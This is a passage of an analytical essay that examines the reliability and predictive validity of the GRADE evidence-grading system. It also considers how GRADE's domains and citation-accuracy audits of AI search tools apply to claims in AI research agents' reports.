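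Kumar, Miladinovic and colleagues (2016), in *GRADE guidelines system is reproducible when instructions are clearly operationalized*, studied a guideline panel with still less preparation. Its 18 members, who were deciding when to give platelet transfusions, had heard two one-hour lectures on GRADE. Their weighted kappa for the quality of the evidence was 0.68. They agreed less about patients' values (0.44), the balance of benefits and harms (0.40) and the use of resources (0.28). They mostly agreed on whether to recommend for or against a treatment (0.74) but agreed much less on whether the recommendation should be strong or weak (0.39). The 0.68 should be discounted somewhat because the panel worked from a prepared GRADE summary of the evidence, which normally includes a judgement on each domain.

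Working in pairs gives mixed results. Consensus did not improve agreement among Mustafa and colleagues' raters. In the AHRQ test, agreement on the precision of randomized trials rose from 0.23 to 0.47 after pairs reconciled their scores, but agreement on the overall grade rose only from 0.20 to 0.24. One reason may be that each pair came from the same institution, so discussion could catch slips but not habits that both raters shared.

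The type of evidence matters more. In the AHRQ test, reviewers agreed fairly well about risk of bias in randomized trials (0.67) but hardly at all in observational studies (0.11). They also agreed more when results were pooled. In one exercise, comparing how well two antidepressants worked, they had five trials with a pooled estimate and a confidence interval, and 82% called the evidence precise. In another, comparing how often the same drugs caused nausea, they had five trials of about the same total size but no pooled estimate, and they split 45% to 55%. *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2013), a journal article on the same test, lists three kinds of evidence that caused particular trouble: mixtures of trials and observational studies, outcomes that studies had measured in different ways, and results that seemed to show no difference.

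A grade can also depend on the rater's choice of threshold. Hartling and colleagues found that they had to decide in advance how large an effect would change a clinical decision, which is called the minimal important difference (MID). Reviewers did not routinely do this, and some fields have no accepted figure. Two raters who read the home-monitoring trials the same way and applied the rules correctly could therefore give different grades because they chose different MIDs, and a reliability study would count this as a disagreement.

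In a newer study, *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) asked 13 trained assessors to rate four network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once, partly by using trials of two treatments against a third to infer how the two differ. With GRADE, agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.70 on a weighted version of Gwet's statistic. According to an earlier presentation of the work, *Comparison between CINeMA and GRADE to assess the certainty of evidence* (Minozzi, Cinquini and Del Giovane, 2024), the organisers set the thresholds (MIDs) beforehand and took the ratings for risk of bias and indirectness from the original reviews. The assessors thus had much less to disagree about than Hartling's raters did. Only three or four people rated each network, and the intervals are wide,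 with the one for the 0.49 estimate running from 0.23 to 0.76.

Even so, the assessors did not find the task easy. The median time to assess one network with GRADE was between 160 and 481 minutes. In *An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA* (Battain, Lamiani and colleagues, 2026), they praised GRADE's transparency but called it slow and open to subjectivity. They also found it hard to judge imprecision against a minimal important difference (MID), and several wanted more training.

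These differences in set-up may also explain why researchers disagree about which domain is hardest to grade consistently. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier reliability work and reported that raters agreed most about imprecision and risk of bias, and least about indirectness. Hartling and colleagues found the reverse in two of their three reviews. Their raters often had no pooled estimate, and mostly judged directness only by whether the outcome was a surrogate and whether the trials compared the treatments head to head.

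Raters can also agree on every domain and still give different grades. In the nausea exercise, five pairs of reviewers all scored the evidence as medium risk of bias, consistent, direct and imprecise. Three of those pairs then graded it "moderate", one "low" and one "insufficient", the agency's lowest grade. The agency let teams combine domain scores by any method they could explain. GRADE's firmer procedure should prevent some of this disagreement, but Guyatt also relies on whether the final rating feels right, which allows some disagreement to return.

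Two raters agreed almost completely when they started from ratings suggested by fixed rules. Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, wrote decision rules for three domains and the overall rating, and had a program apply them to 374 comparisons between treatments. The two raters then looked at the data and confirmed or changed each suggestion. Their agreement was between 0.96 and 1.00. However, both had seen the same suggestion before giving their own rating, and 292 of the comparisons rested on a single study, so those had no disagreement between studies to assess.

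### Two readings of the same studies

*GRADE guidelines 1* (2011), the developers' introduction to an earlier series of papers, states that GRADE makes judgements systematic and transparent but does not remove the need for them. The developers have never promised that raters will always agree. On this view, GRADE should be compared with unaided opinion, and Mustafa and colleagues showed that structure and a little training greatly improve agreement. Raters who still disagree have written down their reasons, so a reader can see whether they differ over blinding or the width of an interval.

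Critics reply that most grades don't come from people in a training study. Hartling and colleagues expected GRADE to spread to many users without formal training, who would make up local rules and reach conflicting grades. They wanted at least two people to rate every body of evidence and to publish how well they agreed. Some reviewers do this. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review of existing reviews, one reviewer rated evidence alongside three different colleagues, with kappas of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.00. The paper summarises these as an average of 0.75, "substantial agreement", but agreement evidently varied with the colleague.

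The two sides are mostly describing different conditions, and the gap narrows further if Mustafa and colleagues' figures do refer to an average of two raters. One trained person's grade would then have a reliability of roughly 0.5, not far from the 0.44 that Hartling's raters reached on the bronchiolitis trials. The critics have the better case about practice, since readers of a published grade usually can't tell how much guidance the raters had. Their case is stronger still for research agents, because a report on a question that nobody has reviewed before will seldom start from a pooled estimate, an agreed threshold or a finished table of risk-of-bias ratings. Human raters agreed least when they lacked these.

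### Whether agreement shows that a grade is right

Low agreement limits how accurate raters can be. When two people give different grades to the same evidence, at most one of them is right. If they agree on a share A of the items, their average accuracy can't exceed A + (1 − A)/2, even if every shared grade is correct. In the AHRQ test, colleagues gave the same grade about 46% of the time before discussion, so their average accuracy was at most about 73%. This assumes that each item has one correct grade and that both people were answering the same question. The second assumption may not hold where they had different thresholds in mind.

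High agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Two people who mark every randomized trial "high" without reading it will agree perfectly. Careful raters using the American Diabetes Association's scale might well all have given tight glucose control an A.

Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015) tested a semi-automated version of GRADE in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*. A person answers a checklist about a review, and a Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities, turns the answers into a grade. Two people used the tool separately on 28 meta-analyses, and their overall grades had a weighted kappa of 0.79. They had often disagreed about whether the studies' patients and treatments were applicable, but the network gave those answers little weight, so the disagreement had little effect on the overall grades.

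The researchers then compared the tool's grades for 15 Cochrane reviews with those of an experienced GRADE rater, and the kappa was 0.11. The two differed on 12 of the 15, and the tool usually gave the lower grade. One cause was that it added up many small concerns that the expert had judged too minor to lower the grade. After the researchers adjusted the network, kappa rose to 0.35, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.87. But they measured this on the same 15 reviews they had used to decide what to adjust, so the tool might do worse on new ones. The expert isn't necessarily right, since adding up small concerns is a defensible way to grade, but the 0.79 is evidence only that the tool is consistent.

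Two grading systems can each be fairly consistent and still produce nearly opposite verdicts. In *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*, Wu, Chung and colleagues randomly assigned raters to learn either GRADE or the researchers' own rival system, CHIMERAS, and had both groups grade the same 100 Cochrane reviews. The intraclass correlation was 0.38 for individual GRADE raters and 0.52 for pairs who had reached a consensus. With CHIMERAS, the figures were 0.54 and 0.78. The GRADE group rated the evidence as low or very low in 77% of the reviews, and the CHIMERAS group did so in 10%. The CHIMERAS group rated it "high" or "very high" in more than half of the reviews, and the GRADE group rated it "high" in 11%.

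Someone choosing a system by reliability alone would pick CHIMERAS and then tell readers that most of this evidence is strong. GRADE may be too strict, CHIMERAS may be too lenient, or "high" may mean different things in the two systems. More raters and higher kappas could not show which explanation is right, but checking the grades against the results of later trials might.

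## Whether GRADE's rules are justified and its grades predict anything

Critics of GRADE argue that its rules for raising and lowering a rating have no good basis in theory or data, and that nobody has shown that findings with high grades hold up better than findings with low ones. The second criticism matters more to someone reading a report, since a rule of thumb can work even if nobody knows why. But the arguments about the rules help make sense of tests of whether grades predict anything.

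### Whether a rater can add the domains together

GRADE in effect has raters do sums. A rater can take off one level for lack of blinding and another for an imprecise estimate, or trade sparse data against a dose-response effect. In *The GRADE System for Rating Clinical Guidelines*, Kavanagh (2009), a critical care doctor, argued that nobody can add or subtract such different things.

Adding the downgrades into a single grade hides the reasons for them. The home-monitoring trials ended at "low" because they were unblinded and the estimate was imprecise. Another set of trials might end at "low" because they enrolled the wrong kind of patient. A larger trial would fix the imprecision, but it would fix the second problem only if it also enrolled the right kind of patient.

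Still, the domains have more in common than Kavanagh allows. Each is a reason why the true effect might differ from the estimate, so in principle a rater could express them all as a distance. Statisticians already do this for imprecision and inconsistency with a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting should fall. On the logarithmic scale used for relative risks, it extends on either side of the estimate by roughly

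1.96 × √(SE² + τ²)

Here SE is the standard error, which measures imprecision, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings, which measures inconsistency. In the home-monitoring example, the relative risk was 0.85 with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 0.95, so SE is about 0.057. If the true effect varied between hospitals with a τ of 0.10, the prediction interval would run from about 0.68 to 1.07. The full formula gives a wider interval when there are few trials. The manager could then be fairly sure that monitoring works on average, but less sure that it would work in this hospital.

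*Simultaneous evaluation of the imprecision and inconsistency domains* (2024) used prediction intervals to judge the two domains together and compared the results with the usual separate judgements. The two methods agreed only moderately, so adding up separate downgrades sometimes gives a different answer from assessing both domains on a common scale. Risk of bias and indirectness are harder to put on that scale, because reviewers seldom know how far a flaw has shifted a result.

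### Whether a step is the right size

Even if adding is acceptable, something has to determine how much each problem counts. *The evolution of GRADE (part 1)* (2018) examined the first two versions of the method and found no theory or data to explain why some criteria were included and others left out, and little instruction on how to combine them. *The evolution of GRADE (part 3)* (Mercuri and Gafni, 2018) looked at the later literature and still found no justification for the rules, although GRADE's developers had renamed "quality of evidence" "certainty of evidence" and published new frameworks for making decisions.

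In *Going from evidence to recommendations*, Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018) consider a trial of an anti-inflammatory drug for pain. Poor blinding would lower the GRADE rating by one level, and so would industry sponsorship if it made the rater suspect that unfavourable results had gone unreported. They see no reason why these two problems should reduce anyone's confidence equally. They add that the four levels only form a ranking, so the drop from high to moderate need not be the same size as the drop from moderate to low.

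*High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis in which trials with inadequate or unclear methods exaggerated the benefit of treatment. The average exaggeration was 11% for poor random assignment, 7% for failing to hide the next assignment from the staff enrolling patients, and 13% for lack of double-blinding. A 13% exaggeration would make a true odds ratio of 0.80 look like 0.70. That could move an estimate across a nearby threshold but would hardly matter if the threshold were far away. A fixed penalty, such as one level, therefore can't be right in every case.

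GRADE's developers would agree that the penalty shouldn't be fixed. Core GRADE lets a rater ignore a bias that works against the conclusion, and Guyatt lets a rater downgrade one step for two small concerns combined. Giving raters this discretion answers much of the objection about equal steps, but it also makes it harder for two raters to agree.

GRADE's rules for rating up observational evidence use fixed thresholds of a twofold change in risk for one level and a fivefold change for two. Mercuri and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They point out that unknown confounders can shrink an effect as well as inflate it, and that no threshold would help if confounders produced the whole effect.

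The last part of this argument goes too far, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose a harmless drug appears to cause a disease only because 80% of the people who take it smoke, compared with 20% of those who don't take it. If smoking multiplies the risk of the disease by k, the drug's apparent relative risk is

(1 + 0.8(k − 1)) / (1 + 0.2(k − 1))

Smoking would need to raise the risk by only 36% to create a false relative risk of 1.2, but it would have to multiply the risk by 3.5 to create one of 2. It could not create a relative risk of 5 in this example, because the formula stays below 4 however large k is. Larger effects need stronger confounders, which researchers are less likely to have overlooked. So it makes sense to trust large effects more, but the arithmetic gives no reason to choose 2 or 5 as the thresholds.

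Mercuri and colleagues make a better point about small effects. In a review of drugs that prevent further heart disease, only 2 of 21 studies had a relative risk below 0.5. The evidence for most useful drugs in that field could therefore never get a higher grade for effect size, even if many large observational studies agreed.

### What "confidence" means

GRADE's levels are meant to indicate how confident readers should be, but Mercuri and colleagues object that the developers never define confidence or say whose it is. A doctor who has used a drug for years and one who has never heard of it may reasonably draw different conclusions from the same trial.

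GRADE's official definition of "high" has also changed. According to *What confidence should we have in GRADE?* (Mercuri and Baigrie, 2018), it first meant that further research was very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate. The developers later redefined it as being very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, partly because further research often never happens. Later studies can check the forecast in the first definition, but the second refers to a true effect that nobody observes directly. Core GRADE makes it clearer what the confidence is about by having raters specify a threshold or range, but it still attaches no number to "high" or "low".

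Mercuri and Baigrie prefer Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form, the odds that a claim is true after a study equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. They imagine a good trial with 2,000 patients in which an anticoagulant reduces strokes by 20%. If a doctor starts at even odds and the likelihood ratio is 8 (an invented figure), the odds become 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. A second, equally good trial finds 20% more strokes. Its likelihood ratio is 1/8, which brings the doctor back to even odds.

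GRADE would lower the rating to moderate or low for inconsistency, and Mercuri and Baigrie ask which of the two estimates that rating would describe. In practice a reviewer would pool the trials, get an estimate close to no effect, and rate that. Both methods would leave the doctor unsure.

Their other example is harder for GRADE to handle. A randomized trial, published in the BMJ's Christmas issue, which is known for jokes, found that prayer helped patients with bloodstream infections, even though people said the prayers after the patients' outcomes had already occurred. Under GRADE's criteria, the evidence could start at high and perhaps drop to moderate because the data were sparse, since none of GRADE's domains covers whether an effect is physically possible. A Bayesian who began with odds of one in a million and accepted a likelihood ratio of 20 would end with odds of one in 50,000.

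One argument for leaving such prior beliefs out of the grade is that readers have different priors, and a reader who adds their own to a grade that already includes the rater's will count that knowledge twice. But a grade that leaves out priors describes only the evidence, so calling it "confidence" is misleading. An agent that grades a claim "high" on the basis of a single surprising trial should at least tell the reader that the claim conflicts with well-established knowledge.

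The same ambiguity may lie behind a dispute over which domains belong in GRADE. *Methodological considerations of the GRADE method* (2015) examined the method's eight criteria and found that only three had an appropriate conceptual basis: the internal validity of the studies (roughly, their freedom from bias), consistency and publication bias. It accepted that indirectness might also count in network meta-analyses. It also proposed that poor internal validity should sometimes lower a rating by three levels, from high to very low, whereas GRADE lowers it by at most two. Mercuri and colleagues raise a similar concern, because GRADE can give a randomized trial with very serious flaws the same rating as a well-run observational study.

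Leaving out imprecision is reasonable if a grade is about how well researchers did their work, because the confidence interval already shows how precise the result is. If the grade is about whether the true effect lies beyond a threshold, as in Core GRADE, it has to account for both imprecision and indirectness. The second meaning is more useful to an agent's reader, who wants to know whether to believe the claim and may never look at the interval.

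### Whether a framework needs validating

Ansari, Tsertsvadze and Moher (2009) gave a general reply to criticism of this kind in *Grading Quality of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations*, published in the same issue as Kavanagh's article. They would have accepted some of Kavanagh's points if GRADE were a measuring instrument, but they see it as a framework that exposes hidden judgements to criticism by peers, and "not an instrument for which reliability and validity must be established". GRADE's developers hold a similar view in *GRADE guidelines 1*.

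This defence does answer some of Kavanagh's examples. In 2004 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes guidelines on severe infection, recommended prompt antibiotics and gave the advice an E, the lowest grade. In 2008 it gave almost the same advice a 1B for patients in shock and a 1D for others, although the three new studies only confirmed what at least six earlier ones had found. But as Ansari and colleagues note, the campaign had changed grading systems in between. In the new system, the 1 means a strong recommendation and the letter rates the evidence, with D the lowest. For patients not in shock, the campaign still gave the evidence the lowest rating but now stated separately that the recommendation was strong.

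Kavanagh also cites aprotinin, a heart surgery drug that had a high-grade recommendation before a trial showed that it increased deaths. Ansari and colleagues reply that the panel that recommended it had not used GRADE, and that eight of the panel's 17 members had financial ties to the manufacturer.

The blood sugar case is less clear. The 2008 sepsis guideline did use GRADE, and it only suggested tight glucose control, while the American Diabetes Association graded similar advice A that same year. Kavanagh thought even a suggestion was too strong, because one single-centre trial supported tight control and four other trials did not. The panel also strongly recommended "moderate" control, for which Kavanagh could find no evidence.

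Mercuri and colleagues answer the general defence by pointing out that any panel can write down its reasons without GRADE. This is true, but a fixed list of questions does help, since raters in Mustafa and colleagues' study agreed with each other much more when they used GRADE than when they relied on first impressions. Kavanagh instead suggests that clinicians consider a guideline's context and its authors' credentials and conflicts of interest when they read it, but nobody had validated that approach either.

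The defence works for a panel that uses GRADE to organise its discussion and show its reasoning, but not for a label that readers see without that discussion and use to decide what to believe. Those readers use "high certainty" as a forecast, whatever GRADE's developers intended, and researchers can test whether it is accurate.

### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts can be good in two ways. They are calibrated if the stated chances match how often findings hold up, so that about 80% of the findings given an 80% chance do. They discriminate if findings that hold up get higher chances than findings that don't.

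A system can be well calibrated without separating the claims that hold up from those that fail, and the reverse is also possible. If 65% of all claims hold up, an agent that prints "65%" beside every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its labels don't help anyone choose between them. Another agent might give 20% to every claim that later holds up and 10% to every claim that fails. Its numbers are badly calibrated, but they separate the two groups perfectly.

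The usual measure of discrimination is the concordance index, or C index. A researcher forms every possible pair of one finding that held up and one that didn't, and checks which had the better forecast:

C = (concordant pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A pair is concordant if the finding that held up had the better forecast. A C index of 1 means perfect separation, and random labels would give 0.5.

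### A test on 160 bodies of evidence

*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) tested whether the version of GRADE used by the US agency AHRQ has these qualities. Two of the researchers belonged to the GRADE Working Group, so the team had no obvious motive to find fault with GRADE.

The researchers took 50 bodies of evidence from 37 Cochrane reviews. Each body had more than eight randomized trials and a grade of "high". They recreated earlier states of knowledge by pooling only the first few trials published, for example the first four or six, which produced 160 partial bodies of evidence. Thirteen professional reviewers graded these without knowing the final result. Two reviewers graded each one and then settled any differences.

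The team compared each partial estimate with the estimate from all the trials. An estimate counted as stable if its statistical significance did not change and its size remained similar. The team used three definitions of "similar", the first of which was the strictest.

The test also needed a forecast of how often estimates with each grade would remain stable, which GRADE does not supply. The team took these forecasts from its own survey of 208 experts who write and use systematic reviews, reported in *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods* (Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues, 2015). The experts expected at least 86% of estimates graded "high" to remain stable, and at most 33% of those graded "insufficient", the agency's lowest grade.

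The reviewers graded 17 of the partial bodies "high", 68 "moderate", 51 "low" and 24 "insufficient". Gartlehner and colleagues found that "moderate" estimates were about as stable as the experts expected, but "high" and "insufficient" estimates were not. Only 71% to 76% of "high" estimates stayed stable, depending on the definition, while 54% of "insufficient" estimates stayed stable even under the strictest definition. The C index was 0.57, 0.56 and 0.58 under the three definitions, with confidence intervals from about 0.5 to 0.67.

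Even the highest and lowest grades did little to separate stable estimates from unstable ones. Under the strictest definition of stability, the percentages imply that 12 of the 17 "high" estimates were stable, as were 13 of the 24 "insufficient" ones. These two groups form 25 × 16 = 400 pairs of a stable and an unstable estimate. The stable estimate had the higher grade in 132 pairs and the lower grade in 65, and the other 203 were ties. With each tie counted as half, the C index is (132 + 101.5) / 400 = 0.58. The ties pull this figure towards 0.5. In the pairs whose grades differed, the stable estimate had the higher grade about two-thirds of the time.

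A C index of 1 was also unrealistic. Suppose exactly 86% of the "high" estimates had stayed stable, 71% of the "moderate", 60% of the "low" and 33% of the "insufficient", all within what the experts expected. With the same number of estimates in each grade, the C index would have been only about 0.66. The observed 0.57 is well below that, though the upper ends of the confidence intervals just about reach it.

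Gartlehner and colleagues chose those four percentages in a further analysis, after seeing the results, by taking the values within the experts' ranges that were closest to what had happened. Calibration then became satisfactory under two of the three definitions, but this is weak support for GRADE because the team had fitted the forecasts to the data. "Satisfactory" means only that a statistical test found no significant mismatch, and a forecast of 33% for a group in which 54% stayed stable is still poor. The change could not improve discrimination, because the C index depends only on the order of the forecasts, which stayed the same.

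The shortfall among "high" estimates could be due to chance, since 12 of 17 were stable and the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 90%, which includes the expected 86%. There is stronger evidence that "insufficient" estimates were stable more often than experts expected, because under the two looser definitions the whole interval lay above the experts' range.

Gartlehner and colleagues concluded that many of the low grades were too strict. This is consistent with the reviewers calling only 17 documents "high", when the researcher who prepared them had aimed for about 40 in each grade. In a conference abstract on the same work, *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues attribute the weak prediction to grades that were generally too low, but still call GRADE suitable for conveying uncertainty. Strictness can't be the whole explanation,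 because grading every estimate one level too low would have kept the order the same and hardly changed the C index. The C index was 0.57, so the reviewers must have been too strict with some estimates and not with others. Some of this inconsistency was probably ordinary disagreement between raters, whose reliability was 0.56.

### Original and updated reviews

Djulbegovic and colleagues used real grades from Cochrane reviews, which are updated as new trials appear. They compared the original and updated versions of each review on the first main outcome with data in both. They had 207 pairs for comparing grades and 192 for comparing effects, from reviews published between 2016 and 2021.

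In one study, the odds of later changing category were 2.1 times as high for evidence first rated low or very low as for evidence first rated moderate or high (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 4.12). No review fell from high or moderate to very low, and 9 of the 39 that began at very low rose to moderate or high.

This is weaker support for GRADE than it sounds. The figure seems to be the number of reviews that moved up divided by the number that moved down. Among the pairs with usable effects, 33 went up and 16 went down, which gives almost the same ratio. The figure equals the ratio of the two rates of change only if about equal numbers of reviews began in the lower and upper halves of the scale. That may well be roughly true, since the updated reviews in an earlier study, *The quality of evidence for medical interventions does not improve or worsen* (Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, 2020),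 split 80 to 71. But in that study, which counted every change of level, 20 ratings rose, 28 fell and 103 stayed the same, so the tendency for low ratings to rise may not be general.

A change of grade also doesn't mean that the original estimate was wrong. New trials usually make an estimate more precise, and that alone can raise a rating from low to moderate even if the estimate itself doesn't change. Djulbegovic and colleagues found that when a review's grade changed, the standard error was typically about 1.4 times as large in the version with the lower grade.

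To see whether the effects had changed, they then divided one version's odds ratio by the other's for each pair. A result of 1 means no change.

| Change in grade | Average ratio (95% confidence interval) | Median change in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Very low or low to moderate or high | 1.02 (0.74 to 1.39) | 1.12-fold |
| Moderate or high to very low or low | 1.02 (0.44 to 2.37) | 1.21-fold |
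| No change | 1.01 (0.85 to 1.21) | 1.13-fold |

The low-graded versions did not systematically exaggerate the benefit. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider this a serious problem because GRADE assumes that low-certainty estimates are less trustworthy. They call for an urgent overhaul of methods for appraising evidence. They suspect that part of the cause is adding the domains together, since problems that push an estimate in opposite directions can cancel out, yet each still lowers the grade.

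The data don't fully support that conclusion. An average ratio near 1 shows only that increases and decreases balanced out, and individual estimates could still have changed a lot. The median size of the change, regardless of direction, avoids this problem, but the table groups reviews by how their grade changed. Testing GRADE's forecast would require grouping them by original grade and checking whether the estimates graded "high" changed less. The intervals are also wide, especially for the 16 reviews whose grades fell.

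The effect changed direction in only 6 of the 192 pairs. If even low-graded estimates rarely reverse, a grade has little to predict, but reversals were unlikely here from the start because the updates added few trials. The originals included 1,814 trials and the updates 2,403, so about three quarters of the updated evidence was probably in the original too. If the original trials gave an odds ratio of 0.80, every new trial found no effect, and all trials had equal weight, the pooled estimate would move only to about 0.84. Djulbegovic and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at updates with several new trials, but those updates still contained the old trials.

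### Whether stability can stand in for truth

Both tests check whether an estimate remained stable, although readers want to know whether it is true. Gartlehner and colleagues describe the true effect as what a study of infinite size would find. Because nobody can run such a study, they measure stability instead.

An infinitely large study has no random error, but it can still be biased. Suppose six more unblinded trials of home monitoring all find the same 15% reduction in readmissions. The estimate would be stable, but if the reduction came partly from doctors being more willing to send monitored patients home, it would overstate monitoring's effect. A rater who had marked it down for risk of bias would have been right, yet that low grade would count as a mistake under the test because the estimate didn't change.

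Observational findings can stay stable for a long time and still be wrong, as happened with hormone replacement therapy. Djulbegovic and colleagues recall that a large body of observational research indicated that the therapy reduced heart attacks by 40% to 50%, and doctors advised millions of women to take it. A large randomized trial then found the opposite. GRADE's rule that observational studies start at "low" would have been a good warning.

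Neither test could count warnings of this kind in GRADE's favor, because Gartlehner and colleagues used only randomized trials and Djulbegovic and colleagues had few reviews with observational studies. Djulbegovic and colleagues accept that GRADE may be better at separating randomized from observational evidence than at ranking randomized trials among themselves. This gap is important for research agents, whose sources will often include both kinds of evidence.

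Gartlehner and colleagues drew all their partial evidence from bodies of evidence that eventually reached "high", and they treated those final grades as correct. Such a sample is more likely to include weak early evidence that later trials confirmed than weak early evidence that they contradicted, so the 54% stability of "insufficient" estimates may be too high for weak evidence in general. The final estimates also included the early trials, which makes any early estimate look more stable, particularly one based on most of the trials. This overlap should have favoured the "high" grades, because they usually need more trials, but the grades still predicted poorly.

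A fairer test would compare early estimates only with later, large trials at low risk of bias. The blood sugar trial of 6,104 patients tested one claim this way. It would take many such trials, across all four grades, to show whether GRADE predicts the truth better than it predicts stability.

### Using a grade that predicts weakly

On the available evidence, a single grade only weakly predicts whether a particular finding will last. Stability was 71% for "high" and 54% for "insufficient", so a manager who relied on one "high" claim would often be disappointed, and ignoring every "insufficient" claim would discard many good estimates. Grades are more useful for deciding which claims in a long list to check first. Someone with 200 claims and time to check 50 would probably do somewhat better by starting with the low-graded ones than by picking at random.

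The reasons for a grade can help even if the grade is a poor predictor. A manager who sees that a grade is low because all the trials were unblinded knows to look for a trial that counted readmissions in a way doctors could not influence. If the grade is low because the interval is wide, the manager knows to wait for a larger trial. The reasons are useful in this way whether or not each problem deserves a downgrade of exactly one level.

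An agent should not turn GRADE's levels into probabilities by assuming, for example, that "high" means 90%. The experts in the survey made similar assumptions and were wrong about both ends of the scale. Developers who want to print a probability would have to measure how often their own agent's claims hold up. If the true rate is around 80%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 claims in each grade. Gartlehner and colleagues' test had 17 "high" estimates.

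They could copy that test's design by letting the agent read only research published before a certain date, and then checking its grades against later trials. This is much faster than waiting for new evidence, but the date would have to fall after the end of the language model's training data. Otherwise that data might include the later trials' results.

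## Grading claims that are not about treatment effects

Only one of the hospital manager's three claims is about the effect of a treatment. The others are about a company's revenue and a legal rule, and agents' reports also contain forecasts and results from the agents' own analyses. Some of GRADE's domains apply to these claims and others do not. Grading any claim also requires first checking that the agent reported the cited source accurately, and GRADE does not include this check.

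### What GRADE's domains become

GRADE's starting levels reflect how well a study design protects against confounding, which is a problem only for claims about causes. For other claims, the starting level has to depend on which kind of source can settle them. An audited annual report can settle what a company's revenue was, and a statute can settle most of what it requires, but a randomized trial could not settle either. Expert opinion comes last in most medical hierarchies, but it can come first for other claims. For example, the opinion of the judges on a state's highest court determines what the state's law means.

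For these claims, assessing risk of bias means asking whether the way someone produced a statement could have pushed it in one direction. A company that counts its own revenue benefits from a high figure, though an auditor limits how much it can overstate. GRADE's rule about the direction of bias also applies. A vendor's admission that its device misses alarms is more believable than its denial, because the admission goes against the vendor's interest. A separate label records how far to trust the publisher in general.

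The inconsistency criterion applies to these claims only when their sources are independent. Two trials normally enrol different patients, so their agreement is evidence, but articles that copy one press release agree even if it is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a handbook on AI coding agents, gives all practitioner accounts of the same incident a shared "independence key" so that they count once. A research agent needs a similar way to group sources before it treats their agreement as support.

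Indirectness carries over best, because any claim can differ from what its source establishes. Only the things to compare change. For a treatment effect, they are the population, intervention, comparator and outcome. For a revenue figure, they are the company, measure and period. For a legal rule, they are the jurisdiction, the people it binds, the act it covers and its exceptions.

Imprecision, in GRADE's sense, applies only to estimates. If a survey of 400 hospitals finds that 41% use home monitoring, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. A company's accountants don't sample invoices to find its revenue, so the figure has no confidence interval that could cross a threshold. Legal rules can be vague, but more data won't fix that. If a statute doesn't make clear whether a firm that only stores readings counts as an outside company, a court or regulator could decide.

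The risk of publication bias depends on whether the source was required to publish. A listed company must file its accounts even in bad years, but a vendor can publish only the case studies of satisfied hospitals. Evidence can also be missing because the agent's search didn't find it, and this belongs under coverage.

GRADE's reasons for rating up also concern confounding, so they have no counterpart for claims that aren't causal. For example, a large revenue figure is no more credible than a small one.

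### Citation support

A GRADE rater normally works from results that reviewers have already extracted from the studies and checked. A reader of an agent's report can't assume anyone has done this. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that don't exist from citations to real sources that don't support the claim. The standard measure of support is citation recall, which *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) defines as the fraction of claims supported by their cited sources.

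An early test, from March 2025, checked whether AI tools could identify the source of an excerpt. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave excerpts to eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Gemini. It made 1,600 queries in all, asking each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the article among the first three results, so the task should have been easy. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools tended to give wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined, and made up some links. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. The models in that test are now long out of date.

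Later tests checked whether the cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* gives figures from two sets of 100 research tasks. On DRBench, a 2025 benchmark, the share of accurate citations ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark drawn from real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports on an analysis in which one claim in nine lacked support in the cited sources. At that rate, a research agent's report with 45 claims would contain five unsupported ones on average.

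*Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that Haus Research checked 1,826 Perplexity citations for factual claims about 210 technology companies and found that 34.7% led to pages that would not open or contained none of the cited figures. This may overstate the problem, because some websites block automated visitors but open for people. It may also understate it, because a page that gives the right number for the wrong year would pass. The audits show that unsupported citations are common enough for readers to worry about, but they counted such different things that their rates don't show which tool is best or whether tools have improved since 2025.

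A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the cited claim is accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scored citations from 14 models and found that the links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures for every provider. Accuracy also fell as the models searched more deeply, while the other two measures stayed about the same.

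Errors can enter after an agent has read a page correctly. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced mistakes through three open multi-agent systems. In the two with stronger models, the main problem was citation errors by the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. Checking only the notes of the agents that read the pages would miss these errors, so a check has to compare the finished sentence with the source.

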